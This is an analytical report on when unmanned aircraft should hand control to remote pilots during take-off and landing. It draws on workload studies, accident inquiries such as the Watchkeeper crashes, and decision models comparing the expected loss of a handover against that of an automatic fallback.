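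Workload rose during take-off because the crew had to watch the speed, the engine, the centre line and the remaining runway while listening to the radio and looking out for obstacles. Just after lift-off, any sudden downward movement of the nose raised the pilot's stress and distrust, even if it was safe. Workload fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It was highest during landing, when the aircraft had to lose speed and height precisely.

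During these phases, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the automation. The pilot was busy and under stress but ready to take over at once, because all the work concerned the aircraft that might need help. The greater risk here may be that the pilot takes over unnecessarily. The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues relied on five people's judgements after the event and did not measure workload or stress in flight. Any safety pilot on board could also feel the aircraft move, which a remote pilot cannot.

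*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a problem from field tests of search-and-rescue drones that fly themselves under a supervising pilot. The PX4 autopilot would start the motors only with the throttle stick fully down, but if the pilot took control in flight with the stick still down, the drone would drop. Pilots therefore had to move the stick to its middle position during take-off, in case they needed to take over later.

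They almost always remembered to do this, but they often left the stick slightly too high or too low. The mistake had no effect while the automation was flying, but after a handover the drone would begin to climb or sink as soon as the pilot had control. The mistake therefore impairs step 6, although it happens before the take-over request arrives.

Based on the pilots' feedback, Chambers and colleagues blamed the stress and workload of supervising several take-offs. They measured neither, so the tests cannot separate their effects. They decided that removing the task would work better than reminding busy pilots to do it, so they changed the software to let a drone take off with the stick in the middle. They also added an alert for a stick in the wrong position. A field test confirmed that the new routine worked.

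### One pilot and many aircraft

The more aircraft a pilot oversees, the more likely it is that two will need help at the same time. Suppose each aircraft needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more then need help at once about 0.03% of the time with three aircraft, 0.4% with ten and 9% with 50. In practice, overlaps will come in clusters because the needs are not independent. A gust front, for example, can affect a whole fleet within minutes.

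Pilots may still find it easy to watch a large fleet as long as the aircraft need nothing from them. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing at a training facility for Wing's pilots. Six of Wing's pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions. Each session had three quiet periods, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, an encounter with two, and a change to bad weather. An algorithm estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using wearable sensors that recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, eye movements and muscle activity. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores below 20 as underload.

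| | First session, 10 bases | First session, 24 bases | Second session, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in the pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

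More than doubling the number of drones did not significantly change overall workload. The crewed aircraft and the bad weather increased it slightly in some cases, but the average stayed well below 60. The computer model, which researchers might otherwise have used to limit the number of drones, had predicted overload in every condition. Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that pilots do worse as the number of aircraft rises.

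That conclusion is too strong. The study had only six pilots, and all of them supervised the larger fleet in their second session, so practice could have hidden an effect of the extra drones. The workload score is also a sum of seven parts, and those for speech, hearing and whole-body movement were close to zero for people sitting quietly at a desk. A pilot's eyes might be fully occupied without the total reaching 60.

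Most importantly, the evaluation did not test a handover. The pilots could pause new deliveries for the whole fleet, but the researchers had left out the command to land a drone immediately, and no drone prompted a pilot to take control. Monitoring 76 autonomous drones was not hard for these pilots, but the evaluation does not show whether a pilot could have helped one drone in trouble on its final descent.

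A 2026 simulation came closer to it. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi without a cockpit, worked with the US space agency NASA to test having one supervisor oversee three aircraft. The supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers while the aircraft flew set routes between two airfields in California. Ryan (2026) explains in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA sees remote supervision as a possible answer to growing cargo demand, high costs and a shortage of pilots.

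Brinkmann reported in *Aerospace America* that the simulation ran for four days. In some runs an aircraft had to break off its approach and land elsewhere, and in others a supervisor had more than one emergency at once. Wisk announced that one person could safely manage three aircraft. NASA researchers had reported in January that more than four at a time could overwhelm one person. The teams had measured response times, situation awareness and workload, but Wisk's announcement included no figures for these, and the company declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot judge how close the supervisors came to their limits.

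A limit of about four aircraft and an easy hour with 76 drones are compatible because the work differed. Wing's pilots mainly watched the airspace, and one command paused deliveries for the whole fleet. Wisk's supervisors had to deal with air traffic controllers and handle emergencies on individual aircraft. A limit on the number of aircraft per pilot is therefore of little use unless it accounts for how often each aircraft needs individual attention and how many may take off or land at once.

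### When there is too little to do

Pilots with little to do can also be slow to react. If the automation works well for a long time, a supervising pilot has no decisions to make, and their attention drifts. They look at the displays less often and check that the numbers are normal without considering how they are likely to change. When a take-over request arrives, they must first work out what the aircraft is doing and why, which an active pilot would already know. Step 4 therefore suffers most, and step 3 suffers too if there is no alarm. During one of the drone flights that Chambers and colleagues describe, a supervising pilot lost track of a drone that had left its permitted area, and acted too late to stop it from climbing far above the legal height limit.

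In the Wing evaluation, for example, the weather report on the pilots' screen changed in the last part of each session to conditions in which they should have paused all deliveries. The change appeared only as new text, without an alarm, in a display that received about 3% of the pilots' glances. In the first session, four of the six pilots had apparently not paused deliveries more than two minutes later, and three had still not done so at the next check, more than five minutes after the change. Their workload was around 28 out of 100, so they were not too busy to notice. In the second session, only one pilot gave a wrong answer at that later check, although more drones were in the air. By then the pilots had learned to expect bad weather.

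These delays do not mean that the pilots would have taken minutes to answer a take-over request, which normally comes with an alarm. In Williams's cruise experiment, everyone who had sound responded to an engine failure within five seconds. But an alarm mainly helps a pilot notice that something is wrong. A pilot who has not been following the landing still has to find out how high the aircraft is, how fast it is sinking and what has failed.

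A pilot's workload therefore matters less than whether they are already attending to the aircraft that needs help and understand what it is doing. The test pilot with a hand over the switch had a high workload but was following the aircraft closely and could have taken control at once. The Wing pilots had a low workload but took minutes to respond to a change in the weather. If an aircraft handed over control only when the pilot's workload was low, it might refuse a pilot who was ready or give control to one who had no idea what was happening.

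## What accidents and incidents near the ground show

None of the experiments described so far gave a real aircraft to an overloaded remote pilot just above a runway, but accident reports come closer to that situation. The most useful ones concern three crashes of the British Army's Watchkeeper during landing. In 2014 and 2015 the automatic landing system flew the aircraft into the ground, and in 2018 the pilot stopped a manoeuvre that was working.

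Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Its computer flies the take-offs and landings, while the crew sit in a ground station and send commands such as "land", "abort" or "engine cut". The crew never get manual control in the usual sense, because they cannot move the control surfaces directly, but they can interrupt the computer or switch off some of its safety checks.

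### An engine cut at 12 metres

On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 touched down beyond the planned point at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, and veered to the right. The computer did not register the touchdown, so it broke off the landing as the aircraft neared the end of the runway. The aircraft climbed away under power, and the pilot cut the engine at about 12 metres. The aircraft then glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. According to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, a repost of a BBC story, pupils at a school less than a mile away were having their sports day. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* records no injuries.

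The military inquiry concluded that the engine cut caused the accident. It found that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and the crew could have ordered another approach. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* says the go-around would have succeeded if the crew had taken control, but that sentence is almost certainly missing a "not". UAS Vision quotes the inquiry's own words, "Had no action been taken by the crew", and only this version fits the finding about the cause. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the inquiry report, with some passages removed, after a freedom-of-information request.

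The pilot reacted fast enough for the command to cross the link and take effect while the aircraft was still only 12 metres up. The pilot either misunderstood the situation or made the wrong decision (steps 4 and 5 of the response), so a quicker reaction would not have helped.

Neither news report explains what the pilot saw or believed. An aircraft that has landed and then speeds up towards a road may look like a runaway, and cutting the engine is a sensible response while it is still on the ground. Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes and stops by catching a cable across the runway with a hook, so one that lands too far along may have nothing to stop it. But by the time the pilot cut the engine, a few seconds later, the aircraft was in the air and needed power to keep flying.

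A supporter of human control could object that the inquiry judged the pilot with hindsight. At the time, the pilot could see only that the computer was doing something unexpected at the end of a bad landing. Watchkeeper's record also gave crews reason to distrust its landing software.

### A landing registered at 325 feet

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs almost second by second what happened when WK006 returned to the airfield at Boscombe Down in fog on 2 November 2015. The cloud base was below 100 feet and the visibility was 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order, so the aircraft relied on satellite navigation.

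The accident began with the way the computer detects a touchdown. An earlier aircraft, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its main wheels for this purpose. Some of these switches had failed, and rough landing strips were likely to damage them, so Watchkeeper's manufacturer, Thales, replaced the switch with software that works as follows:

1. Two laser altimeters under the fuselage measure a height of less than 1 metre. The computer then starts looking for signs of a touchdown.
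2. The computer subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. In a real landing the wheels push the aircraft up while the nose drops, so the result jumps. If it stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a touchdown.
3. The computer checks whether the aircraft has bounced. Once the bounce is over, it records the aircraft as on the ground.
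4. If the landing has not reached the roll-out within 2.8 seconds of the first low reading, the computer aborts it.

In cloud, these rules could make the computer register a landing in mid-air. It switched the lasers on at the start of the landing phase, about 110 metres up, although they are effective only up to about 50 metres. Their beams reflected off the cloud just below the aircraft, so they gave readings of less than a metre. The aircraft then lowered its nose to reach the approach slope, and the pitch rate reached −12 degrees per second. Subtracting this rate adds 12, so even with an acceleration term of, say, −4, the result would be 8, which is above the threshold.

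On the first approach, the computer began checking for a touchdown, did not detect one and aborted the landing after 2.8 seconds. The crew saw the caution "land status timeout". They sent the landing command again, but the aircraft turned away towards the start of its landing route, so they aborted by hand. On the second approach, while the aircraft was still more than 300 feet above the ground, the computer registered a touchdown and a bounce, then timed out and aborted again.

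The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight. They then selected the "master override", which cancels all automatic aborts. The third approach went like this:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min 8 s | The crew selects the master override |
| 62 s | The landing phase begins, and the lasers again measure less than 1 metre |
| 61 s | The computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
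| 59 s | The 2.8 seconds run out and the caution appears, but the override prevents an abort |
| 58 s | At 325 feet, the computer records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 23 s | At 136 feet, the computer rejects both laser altimeters; the override prevents another abort |
| 1.7 s | At 7 metres, the flare begins |
| 1.5 s | The computer lowers the nose to press the nose wheel onto the runway |
| 0 s | The aircraft hits the ground 35 degrees nose-down |

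For almost a minute, the aircraft descended normally while its computer wrongly recorded it as on the ground. The computer stopped using the lasers 23 seconds before impact but kept the "on the ground" status that their readings had led to. Satellite and barometric measurements of height were available, but the computer did not compare them with the laser readings when the landing phase began. The landing software also did not use a mechanical switch on the nose wheel, which kept the radar and the targeting laser off while the aircraft was on the ground. The inquiry named three causes: the software logic, the use of laser height so far from the ground, and the cloud.

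### What the crew saw and could have done

On the last approach the crew saw the timeout caution, and the pilot's display briefly showed "air jump", the computer's term for a bounce. An aircraft can bounce only if it has touched something, so this message alone meant that the computer had registered a touchdown at more than 300 feet. But the crew would have needed detailed knowledge of the landing logic to work this out, and neither message included a height or an "on the ground" status. The caution was also easy to dismiss, because the crew had seen it twice before and had just selected an override so that the aircraft would continue regardless. The crew saw this warning, unlike the missed alarms in the flight experiments, but did not connect it with the danger.

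The crew could have saved the aircraft that afternoon by pressing the abort key in time. The master override does not block a manual abort, and any abort resets the status to "in the air" by design. The crew had 57 seconds to act, from when the computer recorded the landing until it lowered the nose. After that they had 1.5 seconds, less than the average driver needs to take over a car, and the aircraft would still have had to recover from a steep dive within 7 metres of the ground. In fog, nobody could have seen the dive begin in time.

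The crew had an even better opportunity before the third approach. According to the inquiry, the aircraft could fly for about 14 hours, and it had been flying for less than five. The crew could have kept it circling above the cloud while they asked the weather office for advice or telephoned someone who knew the software. The voice recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the weather. Stress may have made the crew think they had less time than they did. The captain later described feeling under pressure to land within the crew's permitted working hours, although more than three hours remained, and was also aware that it would soon be dark. The crew also believed that air traffic control was becoming agitated with them, but the inquiry found no sign of this in the recordings.

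The overrides were confusing. Before the first approach, the crew selected the "altitude deviation" override, following their reference cards for low cloud. Because of a known fault, the names of two overrides were swapped, so this one switched off the abort that triggers when the aircraft is too close to the ground. The inquiry found that this abort would otherwise have stopped all three approaches. Thales recommended the master override for cases in which a go-around could put people at greater risk, which does not obviously describe a training flight with hours of fuel left.

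The crew of WK031 had probably used the same override a year earlier. On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing the aircraft at West Wales Airport when the system wrongly registered a touchdown during the final approach and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Defence Safety Authority adds that the computer had started checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. It does this only when the master override is on and the laser altimeters are faulty or disagree.

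At 55 knots on a 3-degree slope, an aircraft sinks about 1.5 metres per second and takes about 9 seconds to descend from 20 metres to 7 metres, where the flare begins. The WK031 crew therefore had far less time to notice a false touchdown than the WK006 crew. It is unclear what the WK031 crew saw on their screens, and so whether they could have aborted.

These accidents give some support to both extreme answers to the question. In 2015 and 2018 the aircraft would have survived the approach if the crew had left the automation alone. But in 2015 the automation would have kept breaking off landings for as long as the cloud stayed where it was. Someone had to decide whether to wait, go elsewhere or change the route, and the crew had hours to do so. A rule that keeps people from interfering close to the ground would have prevented the 2018 crash but not the 2015 one, because in 2015 the crew made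 their mistake five minutes before impact, while the aircraft was flying round for another attempt.

### A handover imposed by the machine

A civil accident in December 2019 is a much clearer case of a handover than the Watchkeeper accidents, in which the aircraft never prompted the crew to take over. A DJI Matrice 600 Pro, a large multirotor, was about to survey a construction site automatically. It took off normally, but at about 65 feet an error involving satellite navigation and the compass put it into a mode that requires manual flight. It crashed in a residential area. Investigators thought it could have seriously injured someone on the ground, according to DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020).

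In this mode, which DJI calls ATTI (for "attitude"), the drone keeps itself level but no longer holds its position. In a moderate wind of 5 metres per second, it can drift 50 metres in 10 seconds. The change of mode is also the handover, so the pilot gets no time to prepare. Flying the drone is also harder than it would have been a moment earlier, when the drone could still hold its position if the pilot let go of the sticks.

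However, the software had few good alternatives. An automatic return needs reliable position data, which the drone had lost. It could have climbed, hovered level or come straight down, but in each case it would have drifted over the houses. The accident shows that a sudden handover after take-off can fail, but not that the drone would have done better without one. That depends on whether a pilot who can see the drone is more likely to bring it down safely than software without reliable position data.

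### Interventions the pilot chose

Pilots also step in without being asked, and sometimes the drone does not follow their commands. On 2 April 2024 a team at White Waltham airfield was testing new software on a Malloy T005 multirotor. The drone could not get a satellite signal, so the team could not set up a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The pilot at first refused to fly, but later went ahead because the team had several ways to stop the drone in an emergency. When the pilot selected the automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left.

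Dent's *Automation Again* presents a drone case from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), with comments by the advisory board of CHIRP, a charity that collects confidential safety reports. The pilot shouted "kill, kill, kill" and sent the command that ends the flight, but the software was designed to ignore this command from the main controller in automatic mode. The command worked from a backup controller, and the drone came down onto two empty parked aeroplanes.

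The board would first have switched the automatic mode off again. That might have solved the problem, and it would at least have allowed the main controller to end the flight. The board suspected that the crew did not think of this because they had prepared to use the emergency command for any problem. The pilot also had only two hours of experience with this type of drone. Planning a response in advance can save a stressed pilot decision time, but here it seems to have caused the pilot to overlook a simpler remedy.

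The WK050 and Malloy accidents support opposite conclusions about whether an aircraft should be able to override its pilot. WK050, a Watchkeeper, would have survived if its computer had ignored the command to cut the engine during the go-around. The Malloy drone did ignore its pilot's command, which delayed the end of an uncontrolled flight near parked aircraft. The company has since changed the software so that the main controller can always end the flight. Blocking every drastic command near the ground would therefore be a mistake. A system could ask for confirmation when the automation is working well, but it would first need a reliable way to determine that. Automation can be wrong about the state of the aircraft, as when WK006's computer recorded a landing at 325 feet.

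Even a mild intervention can end in a crash. In October 2024 a pilot was surveying the Thames in London with a DJI M300 that was flying automatically about 1 metre above the water. When the pilot paused the flight to avoid a pier, the drone dropped into the river. The AAIB did not determine the cause. According to Dent, CHIRP's board believes that the downward-facing sensors caused the drop, because water reflects their infrared light poorly and waves distort the reading. If so, the drone's automatic system, like Watchkeeper's in cloud, relied on a height sensor over a surface that the sensor could not measure. The drone was too low for the pilot to correct the drop.

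In the clearest success among these cases, Flytrex pilot Trevor Wischnewsky brought a drone back when the wind rose just after take-off. Weather is the most common hazard in the job. Wischnewsky described the incident to *MIT Technology Review* for *Job titles of the future: Delivery drone air traffic controller*, published on 9 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, he was training as a commercial pilot and flight instructor when he applied, and the company also requires a training course lasting several weeks.

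Wischnewsky chose to intervene, so the case does not show that a handover started by the machine would have worked. It is also unclear whether he steered the drone by hand or ordered it to return by itself, a much easier task. No one knows what would have happened if he had done nothing.

An accident in London shows that an unmanned aircraft can crash when it handles strong wind without its pilot. On 18 January 2018 an Aeryon Skyranger took off in Brixton and met winds above the manufacturer's limits. It could not hold its position and tried to return to its starting point automatically, but a software error made it land somewhere else (AAIB, 2019). On the way down it lost the control link, probably because it had drifted behind a five-storey building, and it hit a tree.

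The two flights began with a similar problem, and only the one in which a person intervened ended well. But they differed in almost everything else, including the aircraft, the software and probably the wind strength. The Brixton flight shows that a fallback manoeuvre can contain faults that appear only when the aircraft needs it. It also shows that a remote pilot may be unable to correct those faults, because the wind that triggered the manoeuvre carried the drone out of radio contact.

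### Comparing manual and automatic landings

These cases cannot show whether people or computers land drones more safely. Military accident records seem more useful for this comparison, because armed forces have used both methods for decades. The US Army's Hunter, a drone of the 1990s, had an "external pilot" who stood beside the runway and landed it by eye with a hand-held controller. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, the left and right controls were reversed from the pilot's point of view. Many of the Hunter's early accidents involved mistakes by external pilots during take-off and landing. The Army's Shadow took off from a catapult and landed automatically, which removed this kind of mistake, but some Shadows crashed because the landing system failed.

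This history shows that automation changes the causes of landing accidents, but not how much it changes their number. If pilots cause half of one drone's accidents and a tenth of another's, the second drone may still crash more often. Comparing them requires the number of accidents per landing, and public reports often leave out the number of landings. Forces News reports that five of the 54 Watchkeepers in the fleet, or about 9%, had crashed by 2019, but that share depends heavily on how much each aircraft flew. WK006, for example, had flown only 82 hours before its last flight.

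Even with the right data, a small fleet makes too few landings to show with much certainty that its accident rate is low. If each landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the chance of 3,000 landings without one is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. An air force would therefore need about 3,000 landings without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The captain of WK006 had flown 39 real sorties on the type. Even if all of them had ended safely, they could not have ruled out an accident rate of about 7% at the same confidence level.

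A difference between two accident rates may also have other causes than the method of landing:

- Pilots may land by hand mainly when the automation has failed or the wind exceeds its limits, which makes manual landing look worse than it is.
- Older drones are more likely to need manual landing, and they may also have weaker engines and slower links.
- A drone that hands over just before it crashes may count as a manual landing, although the automation created the problem.

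Each of the Watchkeeper accidents could reasonably be classed as either human error or software failure. Aviation Safety Network, which relied on news and other unofficial sources, describes WK050 as a loss of control after a manual override. In a table of causes it would count as human error, although it began when a computer did not register a landing. WK006 would count as a software failure, although the crew had switched off the check that had stopped the previous two approaches.

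The best comparison would use the same type of aircraft at the same airfield, with a similar mix of weather, and randomly assign which landings pilots fly by hand. Air forces could do this in a simulator at little risk. The Air Force could also compare Reaper landings before and after the move from manual to automatic landing, if it counts the landings in both periods and allows for changes in engines, crews and bases.

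### What accident files leave out

Accident files contain interventions that failed and very few that worked. Suppose pilots intervene in 1,000 landings. In 40 they save an aircraft that would have crashed, in 950 they make no difference, and in 10 they destroy an aircraft that would have landed safely. The interventions save a net 30 aircraft. But investigators will see the ten crashes caused by pilots and none of the 40 rescues, and might conclude that pilots should not intervene.

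The automation's successes go unrecorded too. WK006's computer aborted two approaches that would otherwise have continued with false height readings. The public knows about these aborts only because the third approach ended in a crash. If the cloud had cleared and the aircraft had landed, they would have been a minor delay on a training flight.

Investigators may also lack the evidence to tell a human error from a technical fault. On 19 March 2025, a Tekever AR3 on a training flight at Aberporth suddenly pitched down, banked sharply and crashed. The manufacturer thought one of the motors that move the control surfaces had probably failed. Nobody could confirm this, because the aircraft had recorded the commands sent to these motors but not the positions they reached (AAIB, *Tekever AR3*, 2025). The manufacturer plans to start recording the positions. To investigate a failed handover, investigators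 would also need to know what was on the pilot's screen, when the pilot looked at it, and what else the pilot was doing.

Workload and stress are especially easy to miss. A reader pointed out to CHIRP that an AAIB report on another Malloy drone did not mention human factors. The AAIB replied that it routinely examines them, but the published report is only a summary. A report that does not mention overload is therefore weak evidence that the pilot was not overloaded.

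Voluntary reports fill some of these gaps, because pilots can describe mistakes that did no damage. Dent reprints one from a pilot who had crossed the United States to map a university campus and felt pressure from the company to get results. Tired and stressed, the pilot forgot to change the altitude for one flight, and the drone flew 50 feet above its permitted limit, a mistake no accident investigator would have heard of. The pilot had been trained to check for fatigue and stress before flying, but did not think of either at the time. But such reports come only from people who notice a mistake and choose to write about it, so they cannot provide rates either.

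Delivery companies are better placed to find out. They make thousands of flights a day and could log every intervention near the ground, including routine ones, along with the wind, the alarms and the pilot's other tasks. They could then replay each flight in a simulator without the intervention to estimate whether the drone would have landed safely by itself. The simulator would have to reproduce the software's faults as well as its normal behaviour, or the companies would wrongly conclude that a drone like the one in Brixton needed no help.

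## Who should have control: comparing the risk of handing over with the risk of not doing so

Designers have to decide when an aircraft should hand over control before reliable accident rates are available. They can estimate the average loss from handing over and from not doing so, and choose the option with the smaller loss. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, made this kind of comparison for whether to stop a take-off after an engine failure, one of the most hurried decisions in crewed flight.

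### Inagaki's model of the rejected take-off

If an engine-failure alert comes on during an airliner's take-off run, the rule is to stop below decision speed (V1) and continue above it. The pilot has only a second or two to apply this rule, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. According to Code7700 (2019), a website for pilots, the manufacturer Gulfstream allows 1 to 1.25 seconds for the pilot's reaction, all of it before V1. In the website's example, a crew that starts to brake 2 seconds after V1 needs another 500 feet and runs off the runway.

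Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes the parts of the model:

- The alert may be correct or false.
- The pilot may judge it correct, judge it false, or hesitate between the two.
- A pilot who hesitates follows one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes that it is working.
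- A wrong or late decision causes a loss, Z. The pilot may take off when stopping was right, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. The pilot may also stop for no reason, or stop too late and overrun the runway.

Inagaki then calculated the expected loss once an alert has come on. In outline, it is

E[Z | alert] = P(correct) × (average loss if the alert is correct) + P(false) × (average loss if it is false).

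The averages depend on who decides. L_AS is the expected loss if an automated system decides, L_TP if a trustful pilot does, and L_DP if a distrustful pilot does. Their order changes as the aircraft gains speed:

| When the alert comes on | Who can still start to stop by V1 | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot or the computer | L_DP ≤ L_TP ≤ L_AS |
| Near V1 | The computer, or a pilot who does not hesitate | L_DP ≤ L_TP; L_AS may be higher or lower |
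| Almost at V1 | Only the computer | L_DP ≤ L_TP; L_AS may be higher or lower |
| Almost at V1, too late for anyone to stop | Nobody | L_AS ≤ L_DP ≤ L_TP |

Inagaki concludes that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, even though the pilot may be slow or wrong, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds between these, Inagaki concludes that the better choice depends on the circumstances.

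In the last row, nobody can stop in time, so the right action is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. The computer can choose this without knowing anything about the engine, while a pilot who believes the alert may brake and overrun the runway. Far below V1, the right action depends on whether the alert is true, and a pilot may recognise a false alert that a computer would act on. The computer therefore gets authority near V1 because the decision is simpler there. Some other decisions near the ground are similar, but others depend on what has failed. On a landing approach, for example, a go-around is a good response to many sensor faults but not to a dead engine.

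### Why a better display was not enough

Part of the pilot's difficulty is interpreting an "engine failure" alert, which means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it. Inagaki concluded that conventional warnings do not reduce accidents in rejected take-offs. If the display instead showed "Go" or "Abort", the three expected losses in the last row would be equal in the model, and the pilot could keep authority throughout.

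Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested this idea in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. They varied the display, the timing of the alert and who had authority. In one mode the pilot decided everything, and in the other the computer could take over and continue the take-off if it determined that the pilot could not begin stopping by V1. Inagaki reports that the "Go" or "Abort" message helped people decide correctly, but that some still overran the runway when they had full authority, while nobody did when the computer could take over.

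The second result is not surprising, because the computer's task was to prevent late stops and it apparently had the correct speed, which a real computer might not have. The result for the display is more informative, because even people who were shown the right answer sometimes acted wrongly or too late.

Advice of this kind also goes out of date quickly. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) again found that "Go" or "Abort" messages worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution, but argued that such messages are valid only briefly, which may affect people's trust in the automation. "Abort" can be correct at one moment and dangerous a second later. For a remote pilot with a one-second delay each way, the message could be wrong by the time it appears, and the pilot's command would reach the aircraft later still.

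In Inagaki's model, a pilot on board has control at the start, and control passes to the machine. In an unmanned aircraft that takes off or lands automatically, the machine already has control, so the same reasoning counts against handing it to the pilot when time is short. But an unmanned aircraft may have no response as safe as continuing a take-off on the remaining engine, so its designers also have to consider how safe it would be to leave the machine in control.

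### A rule for unmanned aircraft

Let p be the chance that the remote pilot responds correctly and in time, and q the chance that the fallback manoeuvre succeeds. L_H is the loss from a failed handover, L_F the loss from a failed fallback, and C the cost of an aborted flight, such as a late delivery. The aircraft should hand over only if

(1 − p) × L_H < (1 − q) × L_F + C.

The left side is the expected loss from handing over, and the right side is the expected loss from flying the fallback manoeuvre. The rule assumes that the automation gives up control as soon as it requests help, so the aircraft is lost if the pilot does nothing. It also assumes that a successful handover saves the flight and that a fallback always ends it.

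If a crash causes the same loss, L, in both cases, the rule becomes p > q − C/L. The pilot must then be about as likely to succeed as the fallback, though the cost of an aborted flight allows for a slightly lower chance. If the aircraft might hit people, L is so large that this allowance is close to zero. A company that hands over to an overloaded pilot to save a delivery greatly overvalues C or greatly undervalues L.

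The rule leaves out the pilot's attention, which other aircraft may need. Including it can increase incidents. In a model described in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the time the human spent in control, and incidents rose from about 5.1 to 6.2. Minimising total cost can therefore mean accepting more incidents to save human effort, so a company should state what it has counted as a cost.

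### Where the answer flips

This example uses illustrative numbers. A crash is a loss of 100 units and an aborted flight is a loss of 1. The fallback manoeuvre is an automatic go-around that succeeds 95% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 6, so a handover is better only if p, the pilot's probability of avoiding a crash, is above 94%.

The aircraft is landing, as in the earlier example, and its overloaded remote pilot is connected over the slower satellite link. Response times for such pilots follow a log-normal curve, with half responding within 8 seconds and 95% within about 18 seconds. Of those who respond, 3% do the wrong thing.

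| Height at the request | Time left for the pilot | p | Expected loss from handing over | Expected loss from the fallback | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 4.3 s | 10% | 90 | 6 | Fallback |
| 30 m | 13.6 s | 83% | 17 | 6 | Fallback |
| 60 m | 32.1 s | 97% | 3 | 6 | Handover |

The automation should keep control below about 41 metres and hand it to the pilot above that height. At 30 metres the pilot would probably save the aircraft, but the go-around is still the better choice because it fails less often.

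The delay over this link is another reason to avoid a handover at 15 metres, besides overload. A pilot with the reaction times of the undistracted drivers described earlier would be too late about 22% of the time. With the same 3% of wrong actions, p would be about 76%, well short of 94%. Over a fast local link, p would be about 94%, and the two choices would be roughly equal.

Other inputs move the answer a long way:

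- If only 30% of fallback manoeuvres succeed, for example because the aircraft has lost its position data, the expected loss from the fallback rises to 71. A handover is then better from about 18 metres upwards, even to this overloaded pilot.
- If one pilot in ten never notices the request, p cannot rise above about 87%, however high the aircraft is. With the original go-around, the automation should then keep control at every height. In the flight experiment by Callan and colleagues, pilots flying by hand missed 38% of alarms.
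- If a failed handover does twice as much damage as a failed fallback, perhaps because the pilot steers away from the runway and towards houses, p must exceed 97%. This pilot never reaches that figure.

A designer who knows p and q only roughly can still use the rule when one is clearly larger than the other. At 15 metres, p could be six times its value in the table without changing the answer. Between about 30 and 50 metres, a small error in either number could reverse the answer.

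### Handing over because the automation is doing badly

A simpler policy hands over whenever the automation is performing badly, regardless of p. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) compared this policy with three others on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height. The score penalised errors in height and speed, as well as each attempt to change who was in control.

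| Who controls the drone | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the automation | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| The human whenever the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Whoever has the lower expected future cost | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Handing over because of the error alone was worse than never handing over. The best policy compared the future penalties under each controller, added a penalty for switching, and accounted for how likely the human was to step in without a request. Banik and Hovakimyan set the penalty at 0.3 for the human's action and 0.2 for the automation's, so relying on the human to step in was worthwhile only if that likelihood was at least 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. The likelihood of stepping in is different from p, because a person may be likely both to step in and to make a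 mistake.

The simulated human was a mathematical controller that corrected errors quickly and never misunderstood anything. The descent lasted three seconds, about as long as an average driver needs to take over once, yet the best policy switched control almost twice in that time. No remote pilot could switch that quickly. The useful finding is that a badly timed switch can be worse than leaving either controller in charge.

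### Keeping control until the pilot confirms

The automation can request help and keep flying until the pilot confirms the handover, for example by pressing a button. Inagaki illustrates the options with a self-steering car whose driver is inattentive. At level 5 on the scale of automation, the computer asks, "Shall I let you drive yourself?" and keeps steering if the driver doesn't answer. At level 6, it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds unless the driver refuses. At level 7, it hands over first and then tells the driver, much as in the Matrice accident.

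For a handover to an overloaded pilot, level 5 is the safest of these choices, because silence leaves the machine in control.

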